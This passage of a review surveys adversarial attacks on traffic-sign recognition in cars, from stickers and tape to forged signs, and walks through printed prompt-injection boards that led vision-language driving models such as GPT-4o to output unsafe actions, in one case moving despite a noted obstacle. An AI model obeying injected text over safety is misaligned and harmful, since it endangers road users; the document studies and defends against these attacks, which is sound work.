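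Like RP2, their attack first finds the sensitive parts of the sign and then computes a marking for them. They made an inconspicuous version, restricted to faint greys that could pass for dirt or graffiti, and a visible version with fewer restrictions. On digital images, LISA-CNN's design was the easiest to attack and gave its wrong answers with the highest confidence. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both versions, while ResNet18 and EfficientNet were the most vulnerable of the general-purpose networks. Attacks that worked on the standard models often could not be reproduced on the general-purpose ones, particularly for the German signs.

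The general-purpose networks did not pay much for this in accuracy. On the clean American signs all eight networks scored between 99.3% and 99.9%.

Next, Pavlitska and colleagues printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows how often each network gave the attacker's intended answer.

| Network design | American signs, inconspicuous | American signs, visible | German signs, inconspicuous | German signs, visible |
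|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN, which first straightens the image | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

LISA-CNN trained on American signs, the combination in RP2's most famous result, was the weakest of the six. When the same design was trained on German signs, the inconspicuous marking almost never made it give the answer the attacker intended. Pavlitska and colleagues think the difference comes from the size of the training sets, which had 6,834 American pictures and 51,839 German ones.

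These results don't show that better networks are safe. The five general-purpose networks were tested only on digital images of one stop sign and one 30 sign, not on prints. A rate of 0% means that the network never gave the intended answer, but it may have given another wrong one. The attack also relied on simulated changes of angle and light, without the real photographs that RP2 used, which may have made the prints less effective. CNN-STN, which was trained on American signs, read the digital versions of both altered stop signs as a speed limit with over 99% confidence, yet the attack failed completely when the signs were printed. The camera may not have captured the almost invisible markings, but Pavlitska and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

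### Tape on a 35 mph sign

The security company McAfee was the first in this line of work to move from fooling a laboratory classifier to making a car act on a wrong reading. Its *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of research by a team under Steve Povolny. The team first repeated the published stop-sign attacks on a classifier that viewed signs through a webcam. The classifier handled randomly placed stickers well but misread signs with stickers computed to fool it. Cars at the time did not brake for stop signs, so the team turned to speed-limit signs, which some cars already used.

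They tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had Tesla's first-generation driver-assistance hardware, with a camera system and EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye. With four computed stickers on a 35 mph sign, the car's display showed 85. The team then removed stickers, and the attack kept working. In the end, a single short strip of black electrical tape was enough. As on the 30 signs in Munich, the shape and position of the mark mattered far more than any computed texture.

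One feature determined the speed limit from signs, and adaptive cruise control let the driver adopt that limit as the set speed by pulling the lever twice. When the driver did so after passing the altered sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but he braked well before it reached that speed. Stumpf (2020) reports in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the car was rolling slowly when the driver engaged cruise control and that the recording stops at 50 mph. The "50 miles per hour" in MIT Technology Review's headline is the difference between the two speed limits. The published test does not show a car travelling on a road at 35 mph gaining that much speed.

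Several conditions narrowed the risk further:

- McAfee found that the acceleration seemed possible only with the first version of this cruise control.
- The cruise control still kept its distance from a car in front, as Stumpf points out, so the tape could not make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic.
- A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera read the altered sign correctly, although McAfee calls its testing of that car "very limited".
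- Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest models in early 2020 did not appear to read speed signs at all.

Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas, built between September 2014 and October 2016, are affected. Other makers, including Audi, Mazda and Nissan, also used the EyeQ3. He estimates that up to 5.7 million vehicles could contain it, based on the difference between two published totals of Mobileye's sales. He found no sign that anyone had run the test on the other makers' cars, so they may or may not share the fault.

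McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Both companies showed interest but had no plans to change the existing system, and Mobileye said its newer versions handled such cases. After the results became public, a Mobileye spokesperson told CBS News that a human driver could also read the modified sign as 85, that regulators determine the fonts on signs, and that the system "was designed to support human drivers — not autonomous driving". The company added that autonomous vehicles would also use other sources, such as crowdsourced maps. According to MIT Technology Review, Mobileye did not consider tricking the camera to be an attack.

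The point about human drivers is hard to settle. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but they may have read it as either 35 or 85, and McAfee's post gives no figures for what people read at driving speed. Mobileye's point about supervision is stronger, since a driver who knows the road would hardly accept 85 where the limit is usually 35. But the car passed the number straight to its cruise control without checking that 85 was plausible, which it could have done with a map of speed limits. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports that manufacturers were already adding such maps. Povolny told Beene it was "quite improbable that we'll ever see this in the wild" before cars drive themselves.

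### Attacks on the border of a sign

Attack research since then has concentrated on markings that people will not notice. Stickers over the number or symbol work well, but drivers look there too. *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025) therefore confines the marking to a thin band along the edge of the sign, covering on average less than a tenth of the picture. A second neural network generates the band and is trained to lower the classifier's score for the correct sign while matching the colour and texture of the surrounding surface.

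The study used Chinese road signs and four classifiers that had correctly identified between 96.8% and 99.4% of clean signs. On 265 test pictures, the best digital attack success rates were 92% against MobileNetV3, 89% against ResNet18, 84% against a network based on GTSRB-CNN and 80% against the deeper ResNet50.

These figures seem to conflict with the 2024 finding that general-purpose networks are harder to fool, since two of them did worse here than the old standard model. But the studies set different tasks. Pavlitska and colleagues tried to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer, while the border attack only had to cause any wrong answer, which is easier. The border attack also used larger images, which gave it more pixels to change. The safest conclusion is that a general-purpose network makes a targeted misreading harder to cause, but does not dependably protect against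 an attacker who has a copy of the network and will accept any error.

The physical evidence is weaker. The researchers printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from several distances and angles, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. They report that the attack still worked, and to some extent also worked on networks other than the one it was computed for. But an A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide and an American stop sign 76, so a print seen from three metres fills about as much of the picture as a real sign at eleven. Cropping also removes the detection step, as in the RP2 experiment eight years earlier. The claim that people will overlook the band rests on calculated measures of how closely the altered picture matches the original, such as a structural similarity of 0.929 out of 1.

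### Training, redesigned signs and earlier braking

The most established defence is adversarial training, in which the network practises on attacked pictures. Yan and Yin write it as a contest:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L( f_θ(x′), y ) ], where no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε.

For each training picture x with correct label y, the inner step searches for a slightly altered picture x′ that makes the network's error L as large as possible. The outer step then adjusts the network's internal numbers θ to reduce that error. Repeating both steps over the whole training set trains the network on the worst small changes the search could find. Yan and Yin rate this as an effective defence, particularly against attacks computed on a different network.

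The limit ε is a weakness for road signs because it allows only a slight change to each pixel, while a sticker changes a few pixels by far more than any small ε, for example from white to black. The inner step of training can search for the worst sticker instead, but the network then learns to resist only the sizes and shapes of sticker that the search covers. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Its mathematical guarantee also holds only for changes up to a certain size.

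Another approach is to change the signs instead of the network. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tested this idea against a universal patch, a square of computed noise, RP2 and a stronger variant of RP2 with several stickers. The variant was the most effective, so the study used it to measure the models' robustness. The tests were digital, but the researchers argue that attackers would make errors when printing and placing real stickers, so accuracy on the road should be no lower than they measured. The results for printed signs in the 2024 re-evaluation mostly support that. However, new designs would reach the road only as fast as authorities replace signs.

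Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, accept that the sign will be harder to recognise and change how the car responds. They put patterns based on earlier papers, including RP2, on stop signs in the driving simulator CARLA. Every pattern lowered the detector's score, which was 75% for the clean sign. They then drove a simulated car at 85 km/h towards the sign with the most damaging pattern. The car braked with constant force once the detector was confident enough. It stopped about four metres before the clean sign but ten metres beyond the altered one, because the detector recognised the altered sign too late.

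Their first defence calculates how hard to brake. The software works out the distance d from the known height of a stop sign and the height of the detected box in pixels. A car at speed v then needs a deceleration of v²/2d to stop in time. This stopped the car seven metres before the altered sign. The second defence adds a side camera and brakes fully as soon as that camera detects the sign, which stopped the car three metres before it. With both defences in place on the same map, braking began 38 metres from the altered sign. From 85 km/h, stopping in that distance requires about 7.3 m/s², an emergency stop that might not be possible on a wet road and would startle anyone driving behind.

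A determined attacker would also challenge the defences more than this test did. The researchers drew the patterns in an image editor, based on published examples, and did not compute them for this detector or for a car with these defences. Yan and Yin describe adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the marking to get around it. A second camera is a limited safeguard against such attacks, because it sees the same sticker, and RP2 showed that one marking can work from angles of up to 60 degrees. The braking rule needs the height of a detected box, so it can make up for a late detection but not for a sign the detector never finds.

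## Tests on four production cars

Most of the sticker attacks described so far fooled networks that the researchers had trained themselves, and McAfee's tape fooled a camera system that Tesla stopped using in 2016, so neither result shows how a recent car responds to a stickered sign. Wang and colleagues tested sticker attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024 and presented the results at a security symposium in 2025. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car. While looking for the reason, the team found that three of the four cars store a detected sign until they have driven past it. In principle, this makes it harder to hide a sign from a car and easier to plant a false one.

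### The cars, the signs and the stickers

The team named five models but did not reveal which four it tested, so that readers could not identify the maker of a vulnerable car. The paper calls the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs but not speed limits, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits but not stop signs, and C2 recognises both. The team therefore had five functions to test, using a stop sign or a 25 mph sign.

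The researchers tried three published hiding attacks on each function: RP2 (the later version, which targets detectors), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). These were the only hiding attacks that had worked on unfamiliar networks in physical tests. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each marking on two substitute networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, substitute network and function three times, and also drove each car past clean signs three times.

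The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. The car approached the sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph. These conditions are close to ideal for a camera, with strong light, little motion blur and plenty of time to view the sign.

Wang and colleagues scored whole drives because the cars do not display what the camera detects from moment to moment. The three that read speed limits showed the new limit only when the middle of the car was level with the sign, where the limit starts to apply. C2 showed a stop sign from when it detected one until the car had passed it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the display did not show the right sign when the driver needed it, regardless of whether the car would have braked.

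According to the paper, the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The team calculated this by dividing the sales of all five brands on their list by 13.3 million, the most cars with sign recognition that dealers could have sold that year. The estimate is generous because it includes a brand they did not test and assumes that all models of a brand read signs the same way. The study is still much broader than earlier studies, which each tested one model and tried each attack once.

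### Two successes in thirty

All four cars displayed the clean signs in every run. The table shows how many of the six markings stopped each car from displaying the sign, and whether the car stored signs in the memory test described below.

| Car | Sign | Markings that hid the sign | Sign still stored after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
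| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5 worked, and each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Both attacks failed when each was computed on the other's substitute network, and no marking affected C2's reading of the speed limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker may have tuned the system's accuracy differently for different signs. They reported the fault to the maker.

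The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on networks other than the one used to compute the marking (18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE). FTE fooled a production car in its original paper but failed in all ten of its combinations in these tests.

The two averages measure different things, so the drop alone does not show how good production systems are. Attack papers usually count the frames in which a research network misses the sign, whereas the 6.67% is based on whole drives. A marking that hides a sign in half of all frames may fail on every drive, because the car needs to detect the sign only once or for a short time.

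Each combination also had only three runs, so a marking that worked on half of all drives would still fail all three about one time in eight. The ten failures of FTE are much stronger evidence, since an attack that worked on 89.8% of drives would fail three times in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

An average over four cars also means little to the owner of any one of them. Someone who wanted to hide a stop sign from C2 could rent that model, try the six markings in a car park and find two that worked every time. The owner of a C2 cannot learn this from the paper, which does not name the model.

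### How the memory came to light

A camera behind the windscreen cannot see a sign level with the middle of the car, so a car that shows the speed limit at that point must have stored it earlier. Ordinary tracking could explain this over a short distance, since trackers typically keep an object they have lost sight of for up to three seconds. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the cars delete a stored sign after a certain time or only after passing a certain place.

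The researchers parked the car, held up a sign at the roadside ahead for one or three seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. If the car had stored a stop sign, it would keep displaying it until it passed the spot. If it had stored a speed limit, its display would stay unchanged until it reached the spot and would then show the new limit.

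C2, C3 and C4 did this in every run with every sign they recognise, even after a one-second view and a 60-second wait. The cars had stored each sign's type and position, and they cleared the entry when they passed that position. This is spatial memorization. C1 showed no evidence of it, since it had lost the stop sign in every run. The shortest wait was 20 seconds, so C1 may still remember a sign for a few seconds, as a tracker does.

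Spatial memorization retains a sign for much longer than the tracking in Apollo, which drops a sign within a fraction of a second of losing it. If a car with spatial memorization detects a stop sign 40 metres away and then loses sight of it behind a parked van, the car still displays the sign when it reaches the junction.

If the camera briefly mistakes a poster for a stop sign, the same feature makes the car keep the false sign just as reliably as a real one.

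### Measuring a whole approach

Wang and colleagues show that the usual measure of an attack, its average success over all frames or all distances, can be misleading for a car with such a memory. In their example, an attack never works on one half of the approach and always works on the other, so its average success is 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern would fail every time, because the car would detect and store the sign on the half where the attack doesn't work. An attack that plants a false sign would succeed every time, because the car would store the false sign on the half where the attack works.

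A better measure has to follow the approach from beginning to end. Let d be the distance from which the car can detect a clean sign, v its speed, and t the shortest time for which it must see a sign to store it. In time t the car covers v·t metres, so the approach contains

m = d / (v·t)

stretches, each long enough for the car to store the sign. Let hⱼ be the probability that a hiding attack works in stretch j. The attack has to work in every stretch, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. If the stretches are independent of each other, the probability of this is the product

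h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ.

For a false sign, let aⱼ be the probability that the car detects it in stretch j. The attack fails only if the car misses the false sign in every stretch, which has the probability (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ). Its chance of success is therefore

1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ).

Researchers rarely measure their attacks in stretches of exactly v·t metres. The formulas in the paper therefore accept measurements from any number n of equal segments. If fᵢ is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack works, then

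SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

for hiding attacks, and

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

for appearing attacks. The exponent converts segments into stretches. If each segment is half a stretch long, m/n is one half, and two neighbouring segments with hiding rates of 90% and 40% together count as √0.9 × √0.4, or 60%.

If an approach has five stretches and an attack works 80% of the time in each, a hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%. At 50% per stretch the gap is wider, with 3.1% for hiding and 96.9% for the false sign. Wang and colleagues prove that with equal rates a false sign is never harder to achieve than a hidden one, as long as the approach contains at least one full stretch. Hiding a sign requires the attack to work in every stretch, and any attack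 that does so also works in at least one, which is enough to plant a false sign.

The researchers then recalculated the results of earlier papers. When the attacker had computed the marking on the same network it was used against, average success fell from about 56% to about 7%. For hiding attacks on unfamiliar networks, the recalculated success rate was about 13%. Some improvements to attack design had raised frame-by-frame success by more than 20 percentage points, but they added only about one point when success was measured over a car's whole approach to the sign.

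### Does memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues say the memory "might" explain why so few attacks worked, but their own results give reason for doubt. If the memory were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool, because it had no memory that lasted 20 seconds. Yet none of the six markings fooled it in any of the 18 runs. C2 had the memory for both kinds of sign, and it was the only car that any marking fooled.

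Four cars are too few to conclude that the memory doesn't help. C1's detector may be better at finding stickered stop signs, and without a memory C2 might have missed the sign with more of the markings. Separating these effects would require testing the same car with the memory on and off, which only the maker can do. Stored maps could also explain the results, but Wang and colleagues consider this unlikely, and a map would hardly include a portable sign on a car park roof.

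The formula also fits the two successes against C2 badly. At 5 mph the car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. If the car can detect a sign from that distance and one second is enough to store it, the approach has about 22 one-second stretches. A marking would need about a 97% chance of working in each one to hide the sign on half of the drives. RP2 and SIB hid it on all six drives, although their published success rates on unfamiliar networks were 18.9% and 46.1%. Either C2's stop-sign detector is unusually weak against these two markings, or a marking that works in one stretch tends to work in the next one too.

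The second possibility is a general problem with the formula. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if success in one stretch doesn't affect the chance of success in another. Stickers and graffiti stay on the sign throughout the approach, so the stretches are not independent, and neither were the frames in the majority vote that Groß and colleagues tested. If an attack succeeds either in every stretch or in none, a hiding attack with an 80% success rate per stretch also succeeds on 80% of drives, as does a false sign, and the memory makes no difference. Real markings probably fall between this case and full independence, so in the example with five stretches a hiding attack would succeed on between 33% and 80% of drives. The recalculated 7% and 13% are therefore probably too low.

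### Speed, and detections that come too late

The number of stretches also depends on speed, because a faster car gets less time to detect the sign. The next table applies the formulas to an attack that works in 80% of each stretch, for a car that can detect the sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it.

| Speed | Stretches in 50 metres | Hiding attack succeeds | False sign succeeds |
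|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 22 | 0.7% | over 99.99% |
| 22 mph | 5 | 33% | 99.97% |
| 56 mph | 2 | 64% | 96% |

On these assumptions, an attack that almost never works in a test at 5 mph would work on a third of drives at 22 mph. The 28 failures on the car park roof are therefore less reassuring for normal driving than they look, though how much less depends on t, which nobody outside the makers knows. The shortest view the researchers tried was one second. If the cars need only 0.2 seconds, a car at 56 mph still has ten stretches.

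The maker also chooses the time t. Requiring a longer look before the car stores a sign makes false signs rarer but misses more common. Going from five stretches to two raises the success rate of the 80% hiding attack from 33% to 64%, while the false sign's success rate falls only from 99.97% to 96%. A longer look is therefore a poor defence against a false sign that the detector accepts most of the time, but it works much better against brief errors. If the detector has a 5% chance of mistaking a poster for a sign in each stretch, the car stores the false sign on 23% of drives with five stretches and on 10% with two.

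The score also fails to account for how late the car detects the sign. It counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car displays the stop sign at any point before passing it. RP2's graffiti-like stickers, for example, stopped hiding the sign only within 10 feet of it. A car that first read the sign there could store it and would pass the test, but it could not stop in that distance from 30 mph. This hardly matters at the test speed of 5 mph. On a road, the car must have the stop sign in memory before the braking point, so only the stretches before that point should count. With fewer stretches to cover, hiding the sign is easier than the score indicates.

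### Announcements and follow-ups

UC Irvine (2025) presented the result more dramatically than the paper did. It announced that multicoloured stickers on roadside signs "can confuse self-driving vehicles", although the tested cars were ordinary consumer models, and it left out the 28 combinations that failed. It also said that the attacks can make nonexistent signs appear, but the team had tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. The team's case for false signs came from the memory experiment, which used real signs, and from the formulas. Ningfei Wang, the lead author, said that the memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

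Ma and colleagues, who include two members of the team, later tested this on the road. They drove two production cars past printed patterns designed to look to a camera like a speed limit or children crossing sign, and the false sign appeared on the display in 97% of drives. Between drives they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that a sign stored on one run could not count on the next. The result fits the prediction that false signs are easy to produce, but it is weak evidence about the role of memory, because the patterns were new and had already fooled research detectors in most frames. The stop sign pattern, which they did not try on the cars, worked in only 47.8% of frames at night. Ma and colleagues argue that memory would raise this to 100% for a whole drive, but the formula gives about 96% with five independent stretches.

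No other team appears to have repeated the hiding tests on production cars, so the figure of 2 in 30 still comes from a single study. Newer research on defences has mostly continued to test on single images. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a real 35 mph sign with about 19% of its area covered by two printed bars, computed with RP2. Four networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after a new kind of training.

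The photographs were taken from 0.76 to 4.58 metres away. A car at 35 mph covers the longest distance in 0.3 seconds, less than the shortest viewing time in the memory experiment. The improvement may be real, but these photographs cannot show whether a moving car would read the sign early enough to store it.

### What memory does for a vandalised sign

The memory can help with a damaged sign that the car can read for part of the approach. A car at 30 mph covers 50 metres in 3.7 seconds and records about 75 frames at twenty a second. In the Munich field test, with the computed stickers in chosen positions, the classifiers read the 30 km/h sign correctly in 29.2% of frames, or about 22 of the 75. If those frames were consecutive, the car would read the sign correctly for just over a second, which was enough for three of the four cars. With ordinary stickers in searched positions, the classifiers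 read it correctly in 0.7% of frames, or less than one per approach, so the car would have nothing to store.

Black paint over the figure on a Welsh 20 mph sign is closer to the second case. The number is unreadable at every distance, so the attack rate in each stretch is close to 100%, and the product of those rates stays close to 100% however many stretches there are. The same applies to a sign that is stolen or covered with a bin bag. Spatial memorization also doesn't carry over between trips, because the cars delete a sign's entry once they pass its position. A car that has read the same stop sign every morning for a year will have no record of it the day after it is stolen, unless the sign is on a prior map.

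Memory can also preserve the wrong reading. Tape that turns 35 into 85 doesn't have to work at every distance if the car stores the first number it reads. The experiment with the hidden signs did not show which number a car keeps when it reads 85 from far away and 35 from close by. Keeping the later reading would usually be better, because the sign is larger in the picture by then. But if a sign is legible from afar and then obscured by glare or a lorry, any wrong reading at the last moment would overwrite the right one.

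## Forged signs and written commands

Anyone who can put up a board can add a false sign to a road, and even a brief forgery can fool a car that stores a sign after seeing it for one second. Early forgeries were plain copies. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, describes attackers who showed false speed limits on electronic displays. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera. The camera reported the projections as real signs. The researchers concluded that it classified signs by shape, regardless of location.

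A driver would also recognise a projected speed limit as a sign, if a strange one. Newer forgeries try to avoid that.

### Patterns that only the camera takes for a sign

Ma and colleagues used an image generator, which turns a written description into a picture, to make false signs that appeared on the displays of two production cars. They steered the generator until the detector YOLO v5 recognised the image as the sign they wanted. They printed the images at about the size of a real sign and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles, in sun, under cloud and at night.

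The detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. It reported the imitation 5 km/h limit in at least 96% of frames in any light, and the imitation stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 74.7% under cloud. Six other detectors, which were not used in the design, reported the stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames on a sunny day. The weakest result was for YOLO v4, which reported the false sign in only 17% of frames beyond 25 metres.

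The team pasted the new patterns and those from two older methods into 1,000 photographs and ran eight detectors on them. The new patterns succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average, and the older ones in 17.0% and 15.3%. Pasted pictures are an imperfect guide to results outdoors, where the detector DETR reported the false stop sign in 99% of filmed frames, compared with 42% of the pasted pictures.

The 97% success rate on the two cars comes from ten drives per situation on a sunny afternoon. An observer in the back seat recorded what the display showed, so the figure doesn't measure braking. The team tested braking in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for three older patterns. The results differed because the simulated car detected the false stop sign from farther away. It detected one of the older patterns too late to react.

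The team showed pictures to 121 participants to test whether people also mistook the new patterns for official signs. About one in five (21%) thought the patterns contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so the new patterns are still conspicuous, though less so than most of the older ones. The participants judged still pictures, and a driver has less time to look.

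Clothing seems to be a harder place to hide a sign. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a pattern on simulated pedestrians' clothes and tested it on a driving program in the simulator CARLA. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two standing still. Two walking along with the car stopped it in up to half of the runs. The pattern worked on a single pedestrian when the researchers enlarged the figure until the pattern was as big as a real stop sign, so size was the main obstacle. This program also needed to keep detecting the sign, whereas a production car that stores signs might need a much shorter view.

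### A board that gives orders

A conventional recogniser chooses from a fixed list of signs, so writing on a board can at worst make it choose the wrong one. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, has no such list. Developers want these models in cars because they can interpret situations they weren't trained for, such as a handwritten diversion notice. But the models can also mistake a stranger's notice for an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

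Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* ("Command Hijacking against Embodied AI") on DriveLM, a driving system that takes pictures from six cameras, asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the scene, and ends with an action such as braking. They ran it with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open InternVL2.5, neither of which had any special training for driving.

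Just holding up a written command often failed. The researchers therefore had a language model propose texts, tested them on the target model, and used a search program to refine the wording and appearance together. They looked for a sign that worked across many pictures of a scene, since an attacker can't know which picture the car will take. They counted an attack as successful when the model output the action the attacker wanted.

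Press accounts reported a success rate of 81.8% against DriveLM. The paper confirms this figure, but only for GPT-4o on the photographs used in the search. The rate on new photographs was almost the same. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer with and without the board.

| Test | Model | Without the board | With the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
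| New street photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, board on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, board to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, board on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, board to one side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The results for InternVL2.5 on street photographs are weak evidence that the attack works. The model gave the dangerous answer a third of the time even without the attack, and the paper puts an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points on the rates with and without it. The model's poor driving decisions without an attack are the bigger problem.

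The DriveLM test used still photographs of real streets and no moving car, so press descriptions of a "simulated" driving test are misleading. The team pasted the boards into scenes where a wrong action could cause a collision, and took the model's usual answer to the unaltered picture as correct. The only simulation that went from reading a picture to moving a vehicle involved a drone, which landed on the wrong roof in 92% of runs. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* also gives 68.1% for the drone's still-picture test, but the paper gives 72.8%.

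For the physical test, the researchers placed a second robot in the way of a small robot car with a front camera. They printed the boards and photographed the scene in different light and from different positions. The percentages appear to be based on the model's answers to those photographs, not on collisions. In one answer GPT-4o described the obstacle, noted that moving could cause a crash, and then told the car to move because the board suggested it was safe. The model had detected what it needed to stop, so a better camera or detector would not have helped.

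This doesn't show that anybody could do the same to a car on sale. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, February 2026) quotes an unnamed source at a self-driving company who said that no production car yet relied on such a model alone for its behaviour. Mobileye told Ismail that the attack would matter only for a system that did. In Mobileye's own design, one component proposes a route, another checks that the route is safe, and a third serves as a fallback. This is a company's description of its own product, but if a separate program stops the car whenever a person is in its path, a command on a board cannot make the car drive on.

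GPT-4o is also an old model. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in a test on robot arms, printed instructions succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Vulnerability clearly depends on the model, but it may not fall steadily with each new one.

### Text as evidence

The easiest defence is to instruct the model to treat the picture as data and never as commands. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that this cut the success rate of injected text from 47% to 36% in one test, from 47% to 11% in another, and from 85% to 14% in a third. The researchers had designed the injections against models without the instruction, so an attacker who knew about it would probably do better.

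Removing all text from the picture is more thorough, and the robot-arm study tried this by masking text with plain colour, but a car that did so could no longer read speed limits. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, makes the same objection and proposes blurring only the text that a program scores as suspicious. Burbano and colleagues also reject authentication, in which a car would accept instructions only from known senders. Authentication suits a household device, but a car on a public street has to respond to road workers it has no way to recognise as known senders.

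Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured how often models obey misleading notices and how often they ignore helpful ones. In their example, the same written instruction to turn could guide a car around a roadblock or lead it off a cliff, so a filter that checks only the words cannot separate the two cases. Six existing defences made the models ignore too many helpful notices. The team's own defence uses one component to describe the scene and another to decide what to do. It kept more than 95% of the helpful notices and let about 3% of the misleading ones succeed. The main tests involved photo editing and household robots, so these figures may not carry over to a road.

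In a car, the separation could work by having the vision-language model record what a board says and where it is, for example 30 metres ahead on the left, in the same store as the lane markings and other vehicles. The planning software would then weigh that record, but a board could change only the items on a fixed list, such as the target speed or the choice of lane. No text could cancel the rule against driving into a person. This limits what a false board can achieve, but a forged stop sign would still look valid, and stopping is on the list.

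### Checks on an unexpected sign

A false sign at least gives the car something to examine, unlike a missed one. Its size is a good place to start. A sign of width W at distance d appears w = fW/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose the car measures a width w₁, drives s metres towards the sign and measures w₂. If the sign is standing still, then

d = s·w₁ / (w₂ − w₁) and W = w₂·d / f,

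where d is the distance at the second measurement. With f = 1,000, a sign that grows from 19 to 38 pixels over 20 metres is 20 metres away and 76 centimetres wide, the size of an American stop sign. A print on a T-shirt would come out at perhaps 30 centimetres. A pattern on a van travelling ahead at the car's own speed wouldn't grow at all, and the formula would give no sensible distance. Small errors matter, however. If the car measures 20 pixels instead of 19 at first, the same stop sign comes out at 84 centimetres.

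Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, makes it easier to tell real signs from forgeries. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip maker Qualcomm that combines lidar and camera. It detects signs using their flat shape, their standard heights and the strong laser reflection from their coating. It also follows each sign over time and estimates whether the sign is readable, embedded in another object, or relevant to the car's road. The system missed 0.49% of signs on data from more than 60 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many forgeries it would accept.

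The next table sets out how four objects would probably fare. The entries follow from how the checks work, and nobody has measured them.

| Check | Printed pattern at the roadside | Pattern on clothing or a vehicle | Stolen real sign, put up elsewhere | Genuine roadworks sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible size | Passes | Clothing fails | Passes | Passes |
| Standing still | Passes | Usually fails | Passes | Passes |
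| Usual height and position | Can pass | Often fails | Can pass | Often fails |
| Reflects lidar like a sign | Fails on ordinary paper | Fails on ordinary cloth | Passes | Passes |
| Same reading over many frames | Passes | Sometimes passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fits the type of road | Depends on the place | Depends on the place | Depends on the place | Often fails |
| Listed on the map | Fails | Fails | Fails | Usually fails |

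The stolen sign does at least as well as the genuine roadworks sign on every check except the map, and most roadworks signs aren't on the map either. Temporary signs often stand low, on frames in odd places, and show a limit far below the road's usual one, which are the same features a car would use to detect a forged sign.

Requiring sensors to agree gives limited protection against forged signs. Mobileye's example of a majority vote between camera, radar and lidar on whether to brake works for an obstacle. At an empty junction, though, radar and lidar find nothing to brake for whether the stop sign is real or forged, because neither can read it. A second camera network is not an independent check either, since Ma and colleagues' patterns fooled detectors they weren't designed for.

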